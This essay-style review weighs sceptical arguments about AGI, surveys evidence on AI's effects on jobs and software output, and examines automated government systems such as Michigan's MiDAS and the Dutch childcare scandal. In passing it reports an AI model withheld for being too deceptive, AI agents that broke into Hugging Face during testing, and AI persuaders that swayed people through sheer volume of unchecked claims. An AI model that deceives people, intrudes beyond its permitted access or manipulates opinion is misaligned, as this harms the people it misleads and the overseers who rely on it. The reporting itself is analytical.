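In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) goes further and calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". In a repost of the article, *Are you feeling it?*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor points out that people once heard similar promises about computers and the internet, but that those existed and AGI doesn't. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes the anthropologist Jeremy Cohen, who connects popular ideas of AGI with the magical and religious thinking found in conspiracy theories. Thelot writes in *The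 AI Apocalypse* that because the prophecies resemble older ones, the warnings matter less for government policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Thelot's conclusion doesn't follow. Many ancient peoples told stories about a great flood, but the Dutch are still right to maintain their dykes. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, because H. G. Wells described atomic bombs dropped from aircraft in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, before anyone had built one. Leo Szilard read the book in 1932, a year before he thought of the chain reaction. He later said that he tried to keep his patent secret because Wells had shown him what a chain reaction would mean.

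Ideas about AI have also passed from science to fiction. I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features the murderous computer HAL. Good remarked in 1965 that people rarely made his point outside science fiction. A Lawfare discussion of a book by Adam Becker traces the shared vision of AI to the novelist Vernor Vinge, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose hopes and fears extended to turning whole galaxies into raw material. This history is useful, but the calculation about a machine and its off-switch doesn't depend on it.

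Bayes' rule shows what an idea's origin can tell us. If A is the claim that strong AI is coming, then

odds of A after hearing the story = odds before × P(story | A) / P(story | not A).

People told stories about golems and other artificial beings long before there were computers, so they would probably be telling such stories now whether or not A were true. The fraction is therefore close to 1, and the odds stay about the same. The story's popularity, including the number of films about it, is no reason to believe or disbelieve it.

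Heaven's comparison of belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory is fair to some believers. They always expect AGI within a few years, much as a conspiracy theorist can explain away any failed prediction. Floridi jokes that forecasters choose multiples of five. But forecasts of strong AI that give a date can fail in public, as Herbert Simon's did, and outside organisations test the models.

Kelly made a different comparison, to the Pacific islanders who waited for wartime aircraft to return with more cargo. Yet near the end of his essay in The Technium, he admits that the chance of superhuman AI is greater than zero and that engineers should try to give machines values like ours. He just doesn't want that possibility to guide all policy, as he wouldn't want the possibility of an asteroid strike to guide city planning. We do pay astronomers to look for asteroids, and people who worry about strong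 AI are mostly asking for a comparable effort.

### Who profits?

The last part of the myth objection is about money and power. Hanna and Bender call claims about AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract. They mention Eric Schmidt's view that nobody should worry about AI's emissions because AGI will solve climate change. They also think promises of AGI helped a ten-year ban on state AI laws pass the House of Representatives in 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay in Noema that says people manufacture the inevitability of superintelligence through their choices about funding and attention. That may well be true, but superintelligence isn't a myth if people could choose to build it.

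In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a family of ideological movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to twentieth-century eugenics. As evidence, they cite a 2010 passage, reproduced by Globaia, in which Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, promises "future magic" far beyond present understanding. These roots are a reason to examine what AGI's supporters want, but they don't show that AGI can't be built, any more than an origin in fiction would.

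Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that deserves more attention than the genealogy. Engineers make a product safe by testing it against a defined purpose, and a system meant to do everything has no such purpose. If they are right, AGI would be inherently unsafe, which would support premise 3.

The argument from interest also applies to people who deny the danger. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares AI developers to tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. A company that admits its product is dangerous may face regulation, lawsuits or a ban. AI companies want regulators to think their models are harmless, but they also want investors to think the models are powerful. Critics have smaller interests of their own. Hanna and Bender's article, for example, ends by recommending their book, *The AI Con*. Two years after making the tobacco comparison,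 Yampolskiy and a co-author wrote that they could not in good faith comment on sceptics' motives, which seems the better policy.

Many of those who have warned about strong AI had nothing to gain from doing so. Turing and Wiener wrote before there was an industry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objects that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That is true of Hinton's research, and even more true of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders gave the dangers of AI as a reason for starting them. But having helped speed up the industry is not a reason to think someone is lying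 about the risk now.

A speaker's financial interest affects how much their statement is worth as evidence. Suppose a listener gives strong AI a 20% chance of arriving soon, or odds of 1 to 4. An executive who needs investors would have a 90% chance of announcing that it was near if that were true, and an 80% chance if it were false. The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, which raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 22%. A researcher who would lose money by saying the same thing might have a 50% chance of saying it if it were true, and a 10% chance if it were false. Her statement multiplies the original odds by five, which raises the estimate from 20% to 56%. These numbers are invented, and the researcher's assume that she is good at judging the matter. Her willingness to lose money shows that she is sincere, but sincere people have been wrong about AI since the 1950s.

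On this reasoning, Jensen Huang's declaration that AGI has arrived should hardly persuade anyone. OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.1 Astra was too deceptive to release is more informative, because it meant giving up a product. Test results that outsiders can check are better evidence than either statement, because they depend much less on anyone's honesty.

### A position that needs no myth

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical of strong AI without relying on any of the four claims. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) accepts that AI could change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and calls those normal technologies too. By "normal" they mean that people can remain in control and that the large effects will take decades.

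They separate four stages that people tend to treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using the products, and organisations reorganise to benefit from them. The last stage usually takes longest. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. A factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one big motor, and kept the old shafts and belts, saved very little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and the owner could arrange the building around the work, which required new buildings and retrained staff.

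AI is adopted even more slowly where its mistakes could be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it at a hospital. Such failures make hospitals cautious, and regulators more so. Kelly had made a related point about science, rejecting what he calls "thinkism", the belief that intelligence alone produces progress. Cells would still take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times cleverer than ours would still need a collider.

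Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't see AGI as a turning point. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they contrast it with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and immediately changed the balance of power. They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no guidance on what to do next. This fits rather well with the reaction to OpenAI's welcome to the "AGI era" in September 2026, when people argued about the definition and most then carried on as before.

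Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing about benefits, which usually depend on somebody adopting the technology, but much less convincing about harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and no customer had adopted them. A criminal doesn't need a hospital's approval to use a model. An AI company can also adopt its own systems much faster than a factory owner could rebuild, as Anthropic's count of the research led by Claude suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect few mental tasks to resemble chess, in which machines are far better than even the best people, but mathematics is beginning to look like one of those tasks.

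In November 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known advocates of the view that AI is a normal technology, published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo and others from the AI Futures Project, who expect strong AI much sooner. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal, and that alignment was unsolved. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AI will come soon, and doubt that its makers could put it to use quickly if it did, but even they don't claim that it would be harmless.

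Narayanan and Kapoor differ from many worried researchers about what to do in the meantime. They oppose policies that restrict powerful models to a few approved developers, because such limits concentrate power and fail completely once a model leaks. They prefer what they call resilience, which includes better computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A government can start on all of these without deciding how far away strong AI is.

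## What are existing systems doing to jobs and the economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but a well-known forecast suggested a faster change. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation. It gave the timescale as "perhaps a decade or two", which means a date between 2023 and 2033. Tilli's essay used the figure but gave the date as 2050. Since 2023 has passed, we can check how the forecast is doing.

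### Seventy occupations, labelled by hand

Frey and Osborne first worked with machine-learning researchers in Oxford to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable if the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do all its tasks. They took nine scores for each occupation from an American government database, covering things they thought would be hard to automate, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical program learned how the scores related to the 70 labels, then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. To check the program, they trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits, according to Osborne's slides.

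Finally, they counted every job in occupations that scored above 70% and none in the rest, even those at 69%. The 47% is the share of people who worked in occupations above that cutoff. Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

The split-half check showed that the program could imitate the experts, but not that the experts were right. American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, points out that Frey and Osborne kept only the occupations whose labels they were highly confident about, which selects for agreement rather than accuracy. The program also contradicted some of the labels. It gave restaurant servers, whom the experts had labeled safe, a 94% chance of automation, and American restaurants still employ about two million of them.

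In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected to Frey and Osborne's estimate because people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but in a survey of individual workers, only about a quarter of those clerks did their jobs without teamwork or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and her colleagues scored workers by the tasks each one did, the share of American jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. They had trained their model on Frey and Osborne's scores, so the same expert judgments can produce either figure, depending on whether they are applied to job titles or to individual workers. The lower figure also has a weakness, because an employer can give one clerk all the work that involves dealing with people, which makes the remaining work easier to automate.

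By late 2023 the United States had about 20 million more jobs than when Frey and Osborne published their paper, and unemployment was below 4%. This doesn't refute their claim, which was about what machines could do. Their ranking of occupations has held up less well. They thought low-paid work was most at risk and gave developers of application software a 4% chance of automation, but writing code is one of the things large language models do best.

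### What exposure measures

Economists now mostly ask how exposed an occupation is to AI, meaning what share of its tasks AI could do or speed up. The most widely used measure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, counts a task as directly exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A task that would also need extra software counts for half:

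exposure = share directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with extra software.

If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 6 are directly exposed and 8 need extra software, the 8 count half, so its exposure is (6 + 4)/20, or 50%. Many studies use a version in which GPT-4 rated the tasks.

High exposure can mean fewer jobs or more of them. Suppose AI lets each worker produce g times as much, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers through lower prices. Let ε measure how strongly customers respond to a lower price. The industry then sells g^ε times as much and needs 1/g as much labour for each unit, so employment is multiplied by

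g^(ε − 1).

If output per worker doubles, employment falls by 29% when ε is 0.5 and rises by 41% when ε is 1.5. Exposure scores contain no information about ε, so researchers have to look at what has happened to employment.

### Young workers in the payroll records

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with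 the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth, compared with 6% in the whole sample, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job loss. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in them weren't leaving or losing them any faster than before. There was little difference in basic pay.

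The gap is large for the people affected but small relative to the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the whole 21-point difference in growth, the missing jobs would be at most about 1.2% of employment in the sample (0.21 × 0.57 × 0.10).

One result does suggest that AI is a cause. Anthropic publishes data that separates uses of Claude that replace a person's work from uses that assist it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where replacement was common, and was flat or rising in those where people mainly used Claude for assistance.

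Other results in the same paper weaken the case. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank from 18 points to 9, barely distinguishable from chance. They argue that education may be part of how AI harms employment, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. If so, adjusting for education removes some of the real effect. But the pandemic also disrupted the same young people's schooling, and the data can't separate these explanations.

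Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Their relative position rose 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen 30, so a little under half of the fall only reversed the boom. The rest came after November 2022, when these occupations were already back at their 2018 and 2019 level, so a return to normal wouldn't explain it.

The size of the gap nationally is even less certain. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. In the ADP sample, the gap was 13.2 points over the same period. That sample contains few very small firms and more exposed occupations than the national average, so multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans would not give a reliable national estimate.

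A second source of government data gives a result closer to the payroll one. In *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau paper, Tucker (2026) found that early-career employment fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries most exposed to AI. The timing fits an immediate effect on hiring after ChatGPT's release, but some of the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

### The remote-work explanation

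Most jobs a language model can help with are also jobs people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) think this overlap has misled researchers. They compared a ranking of occupations by AI exposure with a ranking by suitability for home working and found a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers are near the top of both lists and electricians are near the bottom.

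Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners. A new employee learns by watching colleagues and asking small questions, and a manager can't easily see whether someone at home is stuck. If supervision costs more and beginners learn more slowly, a firm gains less from hiring one and will prefer someone experienced.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations that were two standard deviations apart in exposure, roughly the distance between carpenters and financial analysts. Considered separately, higher exposure to AI and higher exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect stayed about as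 large, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the newsletter forklightning, reports that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level on the day of the release. On this timeline, ChatGPT could not have started the decline, though it could have prolonged it.

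When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the gap for the youngest workers fell only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. They copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share. The disagreement therefore comes more from the two groups' data than from their calculations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use payrolls from ADP's clients and identify juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler rely mainly on online career profiles and identify juniors by the position they filled.

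On the present evidence, AI probably didn't start the decline in junior hiring, and remote work probably doesn't explain all of it. The gap in the payroll data grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after the shift to home working. But firms might still be adjusting slowly to that shift. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI, and cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

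### Graduates, Germans and Danes

Several other studies find little or no effect from AI. According to OPB, the New York Fed concluded that AI didn't explain rising unemployment among young graduates, and that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that could be done remotely. Joshua Mask studied pay and found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026).

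*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) summarises three more studies from the autumn of 2026. Robert Fairlie and J. Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. In Germany, Melanie Arntz, who had answered Frey and Osborne ten years earlier, and two colleagues found a slight decline in jobs exposed to AI for people in their twenties, but it was not statistically significant once they allowed for remote work and the recession, which they considered the main cause. At the International Monetary Fund, Ando and colleagues examined job advertisements from 110 economies and found that those for exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release. The fall was not significantly worse for junior posts than for senior ones.

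Unemployment rates don't show whether people found the kind of work they wanted. A graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a café counts as employed, so Fairlie and Wu's result doesn't rule out the kind of harm the payroll study describes. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* has a similar problem. It notes that unemployment has risen for young people without degrees as well as for graduates. Since AI can do much less of the work of those without degrees, the institute infers that AI probably isn't what is weakening the job market. That is a reasonable first guess, but graduates who can't find graduate jobs may also be competing for the jobs that people without degrees usually take.

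All these studies infer AI's effect from exposure. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard instead asked about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark whether they used chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found almost no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average effect larger than about 2%.

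Their result is compatible with the American one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little change in pay and no widespread job losses, and a survey of people at work will mostly miss people who weren't hired. Their result also reflects the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, before agents could do hours of work unaided.

New employers are even harder to observe. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses American records from 1978 to 1998 to argue that job losses from a technology show up before the jobs it creates. Losses occur at existing firms, where statisticians can count them at once, while new jobs build up over successive groups of young firms. The payroll study's main sample includes only firms that existed throughout the study period, though its results were similar without that restriction. If AI follows the same pattern, early figures will look worse than later ones, but the evidence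 comes from an earlier technology and doesn't guarantee that the new jobs will come.

### Twice as much code

AI's effect on output should be easiest to see in software, because programmers adopted it early and their tools record their work. The best-controlled evidence is *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, which combines experiments at three companies. Each gave randomly selected developers an assistant that suggested the next lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. But a 2025 trial found that AI made experienced open-source programmers 19% slower.

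Neither experiment shows what happens when a whole company reorganises around the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software firm whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within twelve months. Output would be measured in pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check and merge into the product. The firm paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

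The announcement itself made little difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the firm came close to its target only in the tenth month. The gain was about 50% after the strictest adjustment for changes that affected everyone. He and his colleagues checked whether people had met the target simply by working longer or splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the added batches were larger than before.

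With all this code to review, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated checks soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The firm didn't have to undo changes any more often, so quality may not have suffered, although some faults take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues consider the firm so favourable to AI that its gains are better read as an upper bound than as typical. Even there, the gains barely reached the older parts of the code.

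AI tools have increased the amount of code developers write much more than the amount of software they release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding interactive assistants brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But releases rose by only about 30%. For interactive assistants, Quartz (2026) reports increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in code submitted for review and 20% in releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total app use.

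They explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks, and estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI and human effort is 0.25. A standard formula shows what so low a figure implies. Let A be the work AI speeds up and H the work that still depends on people, such as deciding what to build and approving it. If the two matter equally, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with A and H both equal to 1, so that Y is 1. If A rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.24. Even with unlimited free code, it could never exceed 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made for the example, but the result is not far from the 30% that Demirer and colleagues measured.

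The present figure may not last. By the same formula, the ceiling would double if AI also took over half of the work people still do, because they could get through twice as much of the rest. The firm in He and colleagues' paper had already begun to hand over its reviewing to AI. The small gains in finished software are therefore good evidence of AI's economic effect so far, but not of a permanent limit.

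### Using AI and paying for it

AI affects the wider economy in two ways that are easy to confuse. People who use it may produce more or need fewer colleagues. Technology companies are also spending huge sums on chips, buildings and power, which creates work for suppliers even if nobody finds the finished systems useful.

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American firms whether they use AI. In September 2023, 3.7% said they did, according to Employ America, a policy research group. In November 2025, the bureau reworded its question to cover any business function rather than just the production of goods and services. This immediately raised the figure, so the old and new series can't be joined. With the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026.

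Surveys of workers give much higher figures, approaching half. This is partly because most firms are small, and the Census figure counts a plumber with two employees the same as Walmart. Many people also use chatbots at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI. Both kinds of survey show that use is growing, but neither measures how much work AI does.

More companies use AI than see it affect their profits. In the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, fewer than four in ten respondents report that AI has had any effect on their company's operating profit, and in 2025 most of those who did attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits. AI could still be useful despite these low figures, because competition may force companies to pass the gains on to customers, and some companies may not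 yet have recovered the cost of introducing it.

The effects of spending on AI are much easier to find. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI, and planned to spend far more in 2026. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth.

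It would be a mistake to conclude that the economy would have stood still without AI. Furman himself pointed out that, without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. Imports matter too. National output is the sum

consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports,

so when an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment goes up by $1 million, imports go up by the same amount, and output doesn't change. Furman's figure also includes computers and software that have nothing to do with AI.

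Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, up from 1.9% in 2018, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Those figures cover all computing, from streaming films to training models. The laboratory expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Some households are already paying for this demand. In the grid region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, the price of guaranteed generating capacity rose more than ninefold for the year beginning in mid-2025, and the region's independent monitor attributed well over half of the total cost to data centres.

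This spending could continue for years while office work hardly changes, or stop suddenly if investors lose patience, even if the systems keep improving. Layoffs that help pay for it can also be mistaken for automation. A company that cuts staff to free money for chips may announce that AI is the reason, which is true in a sense, but it doesn't mean that AI is now doing their work.

### Expected losses

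The most alarming numbers about AI and jobs are still predictions. Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The payroll records to June 2026 show no change on that scale, but his forecast runs to 2030. He was describing systems more capable than any then on sale, so data about older systems can't settle whether he is right.

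Employers' plans are a little more informative. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. They asked how AI would affect hiring over the next two years, on a scale where 3 means no effect. The average answer was 2.68 for beginners and 2.83 for experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise the AI, but the managers expected to hire fewer of both. The answers show only the direction of each firm's expected change, so a few firms that hire heavily could outweigh many that cut back slightly.

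The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined needing extra capacity for entry-level work. A random half read that the work required judgment and knowledge of the context, and the rest read that it was standardised. The first group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring somebody, by about half a point on a five-point scale. If managers act as they answered, beginners will lose mostly routine tasks, from which many of them also learn the job.

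These expectations also depend on how well a firm is doing. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to fall further, 42% thought AI would reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of firms whose revenue was neither steadily rising nor steadily falling. Struggling firms may be turning to AI to save money, or their managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

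## What are existing systems doing to government and public debate?

Governments have also turned to automation to save money, some long before chatbots. In 2010 Michigan owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and around the same time an auditor found that the state's unemployment agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. These pressures led the agency to hire private companies to automate its search for fraud, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024).

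### Michigan's automatic accusations

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and went online in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with those of employers. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer checked. Failing to respond or giving the wrong answer could count as fraud.

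One rule in MiDAS spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly over its 13 weeks. If a woman earned $6,500 in six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, MiDAS would record $500 of earnings for every week, including those in which she had truthfully reported no work.

Michigan Public (2016) reports that people accused of fraud had 30 days to contest the finding, after which the state could take up to four times the disputed sum from their wages or tax refunds. Many never received a notice. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes a woman who legitimately collected benefits after a cleaning company let her go, then got a letter demanding more than $13,000. Other people accused of fraud lost their homes.

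Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different cases. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* covers the nearly two years when the system ran without active human oversight and falsely accused at least 20,000 people. A later state review covered more than 62,000 people who had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of those cases, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). MiDAS alone had decided about 40,000 of the reviewed cases, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. An employee had played some part in the rest, where the error rate was much lower but still high, at 44%.

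Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false accusations when cheating is rare. Imagine 1,000 claimants, of whom 10 are cheating, and a test that catches 9 of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest people. About 50 of its 59 accusations, or 85%, are false. An investigator can still use the list of people flagged as a starting point, but an agency that treats it as verdicts will mostly punish the innocent. Michigan's system also had cruder faults, including a data-import glitch that meant it often accused people without the information it needed.

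Claimants, lawyers and local journalists exposed the problem. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) followed a year of the station's reports on innocent people with huge fines. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, though innocent people were presumably more likely to appeal. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

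MiDAS probably wasn't AI. The state and its contractors refused to disclose the algorithms, but what came out in court and in the legislature looks like a set of fixed rules. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a claimant who had made a mistake could still be accused of fraud that year for choosing "I needed the money" from a menu. Once the state had taken people out of the process, ordinary software was enough to do this damage.

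### The Dutch childcare scandal

From April 2013 to July 2020, the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model, a form of narrow AI, to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the model learned on its own which signals indicated risk, and that it gave people on low incomes higher scores. Another input was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) quotes Amnesty International's view that this amounted to racial profiling.

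The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents, most of them on low incomes, and often demanded that they repay everything they had received. The journalist Heikkila describes one mother, Leysner, whose ordeal lasted nine years. She suffered depression and burnout, separated from her children's father, and sometimes had to send her son to school with a hole in his shoe. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.

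Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) attributes the false accusations to the algorithm's design. That gives the model too much of the blame, because people had decided how harsh the system would be. The model helped determine who suffered by selecting files for an official to examine, without showing the official why. The officials then applied a law under which a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family a whole year's benefit. Some of the worst cases began with investigations of childcare agencies, in which officials stopped payments to all of an agency's customers.

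It also took years for outsiders to learn that the model existed. A lawyer for some of the parents, two members of parliament and reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered the scandal, but the use of a self-learning algorithm became public only in 2019. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, later asked dozens of European cities for the code behind similar systems, and only Rotterdam agreed to share it.

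### Better machines, and a worse use of one

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for picking out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city left nationality out of the inputs, consulted welfare recipients and tested for bias. The first version wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds, so the developers reweighted the training data. When the city tried the revised model on real applications, it wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women and was no better than caseworkers at finding errors, so the city abandoned it. The failure hurt few people because Amsterdam had measured the results before relying on the model. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* published the story in 2025, with the city's cooperation.

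Automation can also help. In a 2025 paper, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills reported a randomised trial with American child-protection workers, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Some saw a computer's estimate of the risk to the child and others didn't. Hospital admissions for injury were roughly 30% lower among children whose cases came up when the tool was available. Because access to the estimate was random, this is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The tool was narrow AI, like the Dutch model, but the people using it were trying to protect the family and had other information to weigh against the score.

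General-purpose models make it much easier to automate a decision badly. Building the Dutch and Amsterdam models took data scientists and thousands of old cases. In 2025 ProPublica reported that one engineer in Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team had used an off-the-shelf language model to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The model received only the first few pages of each contract and generated false values for some, listing more than a thousand at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff checked the list before cancelling anything, a step Michigan left out.

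### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Persuading voters is a different kind of power, and general-purpose models can do it in ways earlier machines couldn't. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested these models against skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a persuader, either a person or an AI, for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. The measure of persuasion was how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

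The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, had each done about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

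The AI seems to have won by writing more. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached to compete against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was telling them falsehoods.

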